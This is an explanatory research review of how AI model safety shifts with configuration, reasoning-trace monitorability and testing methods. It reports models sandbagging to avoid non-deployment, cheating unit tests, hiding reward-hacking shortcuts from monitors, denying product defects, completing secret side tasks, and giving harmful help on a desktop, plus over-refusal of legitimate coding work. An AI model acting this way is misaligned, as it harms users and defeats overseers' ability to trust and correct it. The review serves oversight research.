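Mistral-7B shows why harmful answers given without a tool call also need to be counted. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, and all of those calls led to harmful answers. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests for which it made no call. Its overall rate of harm was therefore 0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%. Only two of the other six models had a higher overall rate, yet Mistral-7B would have looked like the safest model in the study if only harmful calls had been counted.

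Whether the models called the tool depended on the request. When asked only to summarise the same page, they fetched it 95–100% of the time. Three commercial models behaved similarly. GPT-4.1 fetched the page for 44% of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 38% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 21%, compared with 93–99% for harmless summaries.

Nawal and colleagues rewrote parts of the requests and found that the action requested affected whether models called a tool more than the topic did. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, whereas replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. The rewrites also altered how natural the requests sounded, so the 19-point change may not reflect sensitivity to harm alone. Still, the results suggest that the models responded to what the user wanted done as well as to alarming words.

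Training models to refuse in writing also reduced harmful tool calls in three of the seven models Nawal and colleagues tested, so safety training can affect more than written answers. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. On new requests, harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo. All three models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests.

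The method was unreliable on the other four models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests too, Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests. Because each model was trained only once, it is unclear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the recipe. Still, the successes suggest that refusing and withholding a tool call are not wholly separate skills. Training in one can improve the other, but a developer has to check the calls to find out whether it did.

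### Claude on a graphical desktop

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical desktop, it gave kinds of harmful help that were absent or much rarer in text-only interactions. In a small pilot, an automated investigator gave the model access to an isolated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. In one session, Opus 4.6 used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another, it helped with the accounts of a group that was strongly implied to be a violent criminal gang.

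Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning graphical interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same pilot, so the weakness was not new in Opus 4.6. It had presumably gone unnoticed in the earlier model because the main audit used text. Anthropic's later risk report covered the same problem and, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), said that both models had knowingly supported such efforts "in small ways".

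The pilot provides examples but no rates, so its results can't be compared with the figures for open-weight models. It also doesn't identify the cause. A request in the form of a half-finished spreadsheet may look like office work, much as technical notation sometimes bypassed Opus 4.6's refusals in text. Desktop sessions also tend to be long, and length alone can change how often a model refuses.

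Later tests show progress, at least on plainly malicious requests. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reported refusal rates on 112 harmful computer-use tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

| Model | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% |

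The share of tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 18.3% with Opus 4.8 to 6.25% with Opus 5. Most of the improvement was in tasks that involved gathering information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The test includes command-line tools as well as the graphical desktop, but its results don't cover the same tasks in conversation, so they can't show whether the gap Anthropic found in February has closed.

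Anthropic has also moved desktop sessions from the pilot into its main behavioural audit, where they have a separate score. It reported no significant regression in Opus 5 on any of the harm and misuse scores in that part of the audit. Anthropic is now more likely to notice before release if a future model has become less safe on the desktop.

The improvement on desktop tasks did not carry over to coding. As coding agents, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests and Opus 4.8 refused 89.4%. Models that refuse more malicious requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports this pattern in the system card for Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In the Opus 5 comparison, Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious coding requests (92.4%) but helped with only 91.6% of the legitimate ones, compared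 with 99.8% for Opus 5.

### A search tool that can report failure

An interface can also make a model more careful. Search tools normally return their best matches even when none answers the question, so an agent can't easily tell a failed search from a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested a search tool that reports failure. They removed the passages that answered 557 factual questions from a searchable copy of Wikipedia. For these questions, the tool returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be there.

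The questions were harmless but could not be answered from the index, so the desired response was "unknown", not a safety refusal. The researchers did not change the agents' weights or the search engine. The table shows how often the agents abstained with the ordinary tool, with an added instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence, and with the failure message.

| Agents | Ordinary search tool | Added instruction | Failure message |
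|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

For the three agents in the top row, the message also cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% and was much more effective than the instruction. The two newer Claude models responded more to the instruction and hardly at all to the message. Search-R1, whose training rewarded only exact answers, abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a failure message, its reasoning referred to findings the tool had never returned.

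The wording of the message also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on about 57% of the questions after the standard message, but on about 81% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

These gains are close to the best case, because the researchers gave the tool the information about which questions had no answer. A real tool has to detect this. When the researchers used a simple detector, set to wrongly flag no more than about 5% of answerable questions, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from about 14% to 26%, compared with 94% with the perfect signal. A stricter detector, which used a language model to judge the passages, caught more failed searches but also blocked about a third of answerable questions.

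Ignoring the failure message was partly justified for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, since they could often answer correctly without the search tool. After a failure message, Opus 5.5 answered about 45% of the questions correctly from memory and about 47% incorrectly. An operator who replaced Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5.5 and kept the same search tool would get more correct answers to such questions but lose nearly all the caution that the message had produced.

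## Is readable reasoning a safety gain that nobody designed?

Readable reasoning is mostly a safety gain that nobody designed. Developers added reasoning modes to improve performance, and the text turned out to reveal a good deal about what a model would do. Some developers now protect this readability on purpose, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each found training runs that put it at risk.

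Readable reasoning can help even when a model refuses nothing, because people or software may be able to stop a harmful step that the model writes down before taking it.

### Why a trace can be informative

When a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model maths, the model writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, and its reward depends only on a software check of the answer. The model therefore gains nothing by making its trace look good. Safety training, however, rewards replies to users that look helpful and harmless, so a trace may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its replies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

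A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the trace and flags signs of trouble. In 2025, OpenAI gave a coding agent unfinished projects and told it to make every unit test (a small program that checks whether code works) pass. A monitor that could see the agent's traces and actions was very good at spotting attempts to subvert the tests.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning traces might be informative. A model may need to write its reasoning down, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

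The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. The layers working on a later token can use what lower layers produced for earlier tokens, but nothing computed high in the stack can return to the bottom unless the model writes it down as a token, which then enters the stack as new input. Counting each layer as one step, a model with n layers can carry out about n steps in sequence without writing anything, and about

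n × T

steps with a trace of T tokens. For a model with 100 layers and a trace of 1,000 tokens, that is 100 steps against 100,000. A task that requires a long enough sequence of steps must therefore pass through the trace.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. But pretraining on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

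On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A monitor can use this reasoning, but a clean trace on these tasks is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done any harmful reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, would take enough planning to require a trace. They leave open whether all of them would, especially as people give models more high-stakes tasks in which a single bad action could cause such harm.

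### What could end it

Korbak and colleagues describe readable reasoning as an opportunity that may be fragile, because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. More reinforcement learning is one danger. If developers reward only the answer, nothing keeps the trace in plain English, and in earlier experiments, models trained this way could stop writing in it.

Developers might also train the trace directly, for instance to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. The model may then learn to write a trace that scores well instead of one that reflects how it reaches its answer. Training that makes replies look good may also change the trace indirectly, because the same weights produce both. If developers use a monitor to find faults and fix them, over several training runs they may select for models whose faults the monitor misses.

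New architectures could remove the need for a trace. Some researchers are building models that do more of their sequential reasoning in internal numerical states rather than in words. The looped models whose refusals disappeared with fewer loops are an early example, since each extra loop adds steps of computation without adding text.

A developer could make most of these changes to cut costs or improve performance, without affecting refusals or benchmark scores. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its traces had become less informative during training.

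They think supervising the reasoning could be worthwhile if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only a little. They stop short of recommending that companies show traces to users. Showing them would let more people report problems, but embarrassing traces would put companies under pressure to train models not to produce them.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

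*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since even a complete and accurate trace is useless to a monitor that can't follow it. The definition doesn't require the trace to describe everything that happens inside the model.

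A monitor's claim that a hint influenced the model is hard to score because researchers need to know whether the hint really did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three kinds of test that get around this problem, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

| Kind of test | How researchers know the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes | A cybersecurity question, with or without a note that the model won't be deployed if it proves too knowledgeable |
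| Process | Only a few methods can lead to the right answer | A maths problem that requires one of a few theorems |
| Outcome property | They can check the result directly | A coding task that is impossible to do honestly, so passing the tests proves a trick |

In each case, the monitor has to find evidence of what happened. On the cybersecurity question, one model wrote in its trace that it should choose a wrong answer, which explained its poor result. In another trace, the model gave a wrong answer without any sign of intent, so it may have been hiding its intent or made an honest mistake.

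The score is

TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because models differ in how often they misbehave. If a model cheats in 1% of cases, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its TPR is zero and so is its score. A monitor that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

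Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning trace than with only the model's actions and final output. But monitorability was very low on a set of ethical dilemmas designed to reveal whether a model was flattering the user.

Longer reasoning traces made models easier to monitor, and Guan and colleagues found monitorability generally quite low with short traces. Oversight therefore depends on a design decision, as refusals do. A developer who lowers the reasoning effort to save money may lose some refusals, as with Claude Opus 4.6, and will probably also find it harder to see what the model is doing.

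Model size also affects monitorability. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by up to a factor of 100, and compared them at equal ability. Replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one that reasoned for longer often made monitorability much higher and ability only slightly lower. The smaller model used more computation overall. OpenAI calls the sacrifice a "monitorability tax". It trained each size only once and judged ability on maths, science and coding, so the tradeoff could be different elsewhere.

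In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, which is evidence against the fear that such training would ruin the reasoning trace. Two runs can't rule out damage at a much larger scale.

OpenAI could also get more information by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint. A monitor that read the trace from the follow-up did better than one that read only the reply. The models evidently revealed less in their replies than in their traces, which supports the original reason for reading traces.

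### How much control models have over their traces

A trace would be poor evidence if a model could shape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports an experiment on how far 13 reasoning models can control their traces, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words.

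The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They understood it, and often a model noted in its trace that it was breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one small Olmo model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly.

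OpenAI finds the result reassuring, on the grounds that a model that can't leave out a word on request probably can't hide a plan either. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because following a formatting rule is only a stand-in for concealment. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet understand why models have so little control over their traces. Developers may never have rewarded them for following instructions there. If so, this is a case of protection by inability, and a team that wanted tidier traces could accidentally remove it.

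Some newer evidence is less comforting. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning trace, more than any of the models current by then. Nobody had noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Gemini models, even the weaker ones, generally have more control than OpenAI's, so this control depends on the developer as well as on the model's capability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, note that the later Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to.

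Anthropic has also seen a small increase. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April. One test gives the model a secret side task to complete without revealing it. With long traces, earlier models almost never succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic calls the change modest but notable.

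### How much models can do without writing

Control matters less if a model can skip the trace, so the difference between needing the trace and tending to use it has practical consequences. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model fully reports its reasoning, and doesn't consider reading traces a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. But it defends the weaker claim that if information is missing from Mythos Preview's trace, the model probably isn't benefiting from step-by-step reasoning about it. Anything the model works out silently has to fit into a single pass through its layers.

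There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview uses the readable content of its reasoning trace when solving maths problems. Its performance didn't suffer when Anthropic replaced the trace with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the exact wording. The length of maths problem it could solve half the time was also much greater with a trace than without one.

A limited form of silent reasoning exists. Mythos Preview gains a little from meaningless filler, such as a counted sequence of numbers in place of a trace, because it can do more computation as it processes each extra token. These computations run in parallel and can't build on one another much, so they are much weaker than written reasoning. Anthropic has not tested all the tasks that would matter for safety, and some, such as subtly doing bad work on purpose, may not require a long sequence of steps.

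Frontier models are also getting better at doing tasks without a reasoning trace. Anwar and colleagues point to recent work from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and say these advances are "already casting doubt" on this kind of monitoring. As models become able to do more tasks in a single pass, monitors will have to rely more on models' tendency to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

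### Training that graded the trace by accident

Reinforcement learning for a modern language model uses many separate training environments, each with its own tasks and reward code. Often the reward comes partly from a second language model that reads a record of the episode and grades it. If that record includes the reasoning trace, the grader can reward or penalize the reasoning as well as the result. This can happen unintentionally if even one team gives the grader the whole record instead of just the answer.

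Anthropic had also exposed reasoning traces to oversight during training as early as Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes that case to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic later reported that a technical error had exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, most of them near the end of training.

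In April 2026, it disclosed a separate, much larger error. For Mythos Preview, reward code had access to the trace in about 8% of episodes, at least 800 times the share in the earlier report. These episodes involved desktop computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 unnoticed.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it thinks some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely is plausible. Any effect could also outlast the error. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models. Those models had learned from even older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

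Redwood Research, a safety research group, took the repeated accidents as a sign that Anthropic's development process was not careful enough for the more dangerous models to come. It conceded that Anthropic's case for the safety of these models relied little on readable traces, so protecting the traces had not been a top priority. It also suspected that the accidents were not the main problem. It guessed that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't sharply separate the trace from the reply, so ordinary training of replies affects both.

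The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. Soon afterwards, OpenAI built a tool to search its past training runs for this kind of error, and found some. Graders had seen the traces of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

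OpenAI looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, which didn't affect the score. In further experiments, it deliberately exposed models to trace grading, nearly always with more affected samples than in any of the released models. The properties it examined didn't change substantially.

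Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its reservation was about rare statements. If a model revealed a worrying goal in one of every thousand graded traces, and the grader marked it down each time, this would affect only about 15 in every million episodes (0.015 × 0.001), too few to show up in average grades. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the monitorability score might not change. Redwood Research thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the grading had suppressed such statements.

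Google's case did show damage. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the reasoning trace as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the figures.

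Over that run, the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61% less often, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

A developer who judged this model by its traces would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so grading the trace probably caused this model to stop mentioning them.

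### Why OpenAI could find no damage where Google did

The two findings look contradictory, but the pressure was very different. As a rough guide, the pressure on a trace grows with

N × f × e,

where N is the number of training episodes, f is the share in which the grader sees the trace, and e is how much seeing it changes the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, f was 0.015 and e was too small for OpenAI to detect. In Google's run, the penalty was aimed at shortcuts, and the trace was where the model admitted to them. An honest trace could directly cost the model reward, which makes e large.

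Even a tiny share of production training can be a lot of training, because the total is enormous. Redwood Research imagines a run of ten trillion tokens in which the grader saw the reasoning trace for 1.5% of the tokens, and seeing it mattered for 1% of those. That would leave 1.5 billion tokens under pressure. OpenAI doesn't publish the true scale, so it is hard for outsiders to rule out a small effect.

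The companies also measured different things. Google measured only whether the model mentioned a shortcut it took, which was the behaviour the penalty discouraged. OpenAI's score covers many properties, most of which would give a model no reason to write less, so a loss confined to one kind of admission could leave the score almost unchanged. A small exposure to a grader that doesn't target the trace may therefore do little harm, while a grader that penalizes admissions can do a great deal. Anthropic's error affected a larger share of episodes than OpenAI's, but we can't tell how much harm it did without an estimate of e.

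### Training a model to be readable

So far, developers have mostly protected traces by not putting direct training pressure on them. OpenAI has committed to this for its frontier models, and it began reporting models' control over their traces in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anwar and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained models to write more informative traces.

Rewarding whatever a monitor approves of would risk teaching the model to please that monitor. They instead reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows it. For a prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. If o is one of the outputs and z is its own trace, the reward is

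r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens, p(o | x, z) is its probability after its own trace, and p̄(o | x) is its average probability over all n traces. Suppose that there are four traces, and that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and almost zero after the other three. The average is then 0.2, and the term in square brackets is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the term is zero, because the trace revealed nothing that the prompt had not.

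Training concentrates on the least informative traces, so that good ones can't make up for bad ones in the average. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by developing a private code that links traces to outputs.

The researchers tried the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had first trained to write shorter traces, as a developer might do to save money. On difficult science questions, the shortening lowered an automated rating of its traces from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the method then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

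The other two models had learned to conceal things. One, a coding model, made its programs pass the visible tests without solving the problem, and the other, a customer-support model, denied product defects.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support model: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
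| Support model: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of what went undetected. The coding model's undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, and the support model's undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to about 2%. Much of this drop came from better behaviour rather than more honest traces, since the training allows a model to improve in either way. Longer traces don't explain the coding model's result, because when the researchers rewarded length alone until the traces were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

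The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the model would give an unsafe answer. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, where 50% is chance) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five points on each of the others. The model also gave fewer unsafe answers on two of the sets and about as many as before on the third.

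These early results suggest that developers could aim for readability instead of hoping to keep it. However, the monitor missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheating, and the training addresses only one way monitoring can fail, which is when the trace lacks the relevant information. It doesn't ensure that people can understand the trace or that a monitor will draw the right conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues also don't know how well the gains would survive further training or a model that was trying to hide something, particularly as models become able to do more without a trace. Extending the method to long agent tasks is also difficult, because the computation needed to generate and score alternative continuations grows with each step.

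## How can a lab find these dependencies before a change removes them?

A lab can find many of these dependencies by giving a model the same requests under different settings and comparing its answers to each request. It is hard to choose which combinations of settings to run and to collect enough requests to detect a small loss of safety. Some dependencies arise during training, so the lab also has to check what its reward code reads.

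### Listing the choices and varying them

A lab can start by listing every choice that differs between products or might change in the next release, including context length, reasoning effort, tools, the system prompt and choices that engineers make only to save money. Quantization, for example, stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes that quality checks can't replace direct safety tests of a quantized model. Configurations with larger drops in refusals also tended to lose their usual opening words of refusal, which fits the evidence that a response's opening words affect whether the model refuses.

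The lab then picks a baseline, normally the configuration most users get, and changes one setting at a time. It keeps the requests the same word for word, as in the study that moved eight models from conversation to tools in five steps.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless version, because a model that has broken down may appear to refuse. A broken model may also be judged unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, some of which required one-letter or one-word answers, and then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts. Some of the fine-tuned models replied with a single letter, and Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A lab that trusted the judge would have concluded that the training had made the model dangerous,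 when the model had only stopped giving sensible answers. The conclusion about a fine-tuned model could also change with the benchmark or the judge, so a lab should choose both before it sees any results.

A lab needs to repeat the same tests on the snapshots it saves during training. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, it found that they were strong in different areas and used the highest score any of them reached. For refusals, the cautious equivalent would be to use the lowest rate among the snapshots. A drop between two snapshots also narrows down which part of training caused it.

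At each release, the lab can compare the new system with the old one request by request. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes the measure

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)),

where g is the type of outcome for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. In the study of batching, D would count all 240 changed answers, although changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. A high D isn't a failure in itself, since some changes may be improvements, but it identifies the requests that someone should inspect. D also misses changes within an outcome type, for example when an answer becomes more harmful but is still an answer.

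*RADE* recommends using both a fixed and a fresh set of requests. The fixed set allows comparison over time, but developers may gradually tune their models to it.

D is above zero even when nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A lab therefore needs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model in the same configuration. Only a difference larger than the one this test finds is evidence of a real change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran the test on 40 configurations and found a statistically significant difference in only two, about as many as chance would produce.

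### Testing combinations

Changing one setting at a time misses harm that appears only when two changes are combined. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open reasoning model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some subtly harmful, and gave a control model the same training with only correct answers. Kaplan then asked both models whether they would take more resources or access than a task required.

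When three-quarters of the medical answers were harmful, the model gave the safe reply 1.2 percentage points less often than the control with reasoning on, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. The interaction, meaning how much one setting alters the effect of another, was therefore

−30.4 − (−1.2) = −29.2 points.

The interaction between the change of weights and the reasoning setting would be about zero if the two had independent effects. A lab that tested the new weights only in their default mode, with reasoning on, would have passed them, and the loss of safety would have appeared when an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

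Fine-tuning on harmless data produced a similar pattern. With reasoning off, Qwen fine-tuned only on correct medical advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, which could be chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 harmful requests, so the figures are rough.

Testing every combination of settings takes many runs. With four context lengths, three effort levels, four interfaces and two system prompts, a lab would need 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 runs. Changing one setting at a time would take only 10, including the baseline.

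Software testers often avoid running every combination of settings by using a covering array, a set of runs in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) explains that they do this because most faults come from interactions among a few components. That finding comes from conventional systems and may not hold for refusals, but a covering array is a sensible place to start.

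The lab needs at least 16 runs because it has to test each of the four context lengths with each of the four interfaces. The table shows one set of 16 runs that covers every pair of settings. Each cell gives the effort level and the system prompt, which is either plain or contains safety instructions.

| Earlier text in the context | Chat | Function calls | Browser | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
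| None | low, plain | medium, safety | high, safety | low, plain |
| 16,000 tokens | medium, plain | low, safety | low, safety | high, plain |
| 64,000 tokens | high, safety | low, plain | low, plain | medium, safety |
| 200,000 tokens | low, safety | high, plain | medium, plain | low, safety |

The 16 runs can still miss a loss that requires three settings at once. For example, the only desktop run with 200,000 tokens has safety instructions, so the lab would not test a long desktop session without them. There are 128 possible combinations of three settings, and each run contains four of them, so 16 runs cover at most half. Covering all of them takes 48 runs. The lab could instead add a few runs by hand where earlier evidence suggests a problem, such as a long desktop session with a plain prompt.

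To find which settings caused a bad result in one cell, the lab has to start from that cell and restore the baseline settings one at a time until the refusals return.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate these arrays and gives an example in which 9 runs replace 36. Generating an array is harder when there are restrictions, for instance when an interface doesn't support one of the effort levels. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* notes that people often handle restrictions by altering an array built without them. A lab that does this should check that the altered array still includes every possible pair.

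### How many requests each run needs

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the baseline and 90% after a change. The share it doesn't refuse has doubled, so the lab would want to know. The number of independent requests needed in each configuration is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With 0.95 and 0.90, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

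With 176 independent requests, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 8 to 9 points or more, so it could easily miss a fall to 90%.

Many safety tests contain fewer independent requests than they seem to. A set of 176 might consist of 44 tasks in four variants each, the format that AgentHarm uses. A model that refuses one request for a forged passport will probably refuse the other three versions too, so the variants add less information than three new tasks would. If m is the number of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of requests is the total divided by

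1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With four variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5 and the 176 requests are worth about 70.

| Requests in each configuration | Smallest fall from 95% detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 430 independent | 5 points |
| 176 independent | 8.6 points |
| 44 tasks × 4 variants, correlation 0.5 | about 15 points |
| 44 tasks × 4 variants, always the same result | about 21 points |

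This problem is common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Reducing it to that smaller figure would take about nine times as many questions. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases of a question made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large.

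Giving both configurations the same requests can reduce the number needed, because comparing each request with itself removes much of the variation between easy and borderline requests. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 90% because the model stops refusing some requests and doesn't start refusing any others, roughly 150 requests are enough. If it stops refusing 7% of requests and starts refusing another 2%, about 275 are needed. If the answers in the two configurations are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the number is 430 again.

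Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments that combine pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller. A lab could also remove the randomness by making the model always output its most likely next token, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested.

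However, collecting repeated answers to the same questions doesn't replace testing new ones. Fifty answers to each of ten questions show precisely how a model responds to those ten, but give little information about how it responds to others.

Testing many configurations also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a lab compares 15 runs with the baseline at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵, treating the comparisons as independent). The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement from about 430 to about 785 requests per run without pairing. A lab may need fewer requests if it treats the first round as a screen and retests only the suspicious runs on new requests. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does these calculations, including the adjustments for related questions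 and multiple comparisons.

A lab that reports "no change" should also report how large a change its test could have missed. With 30 questions on taking resources, the smallest shift Kaplan's test could detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could have missed a ten-point fall in the refusal rate.

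### Comparisons published in 2026

Some labs and researchers already publish such comparisons, although they usually vary only one or two settings. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with and without its chat site's system prompt and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. It found the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so the comparison matters most to developers who use the model without such instructions.

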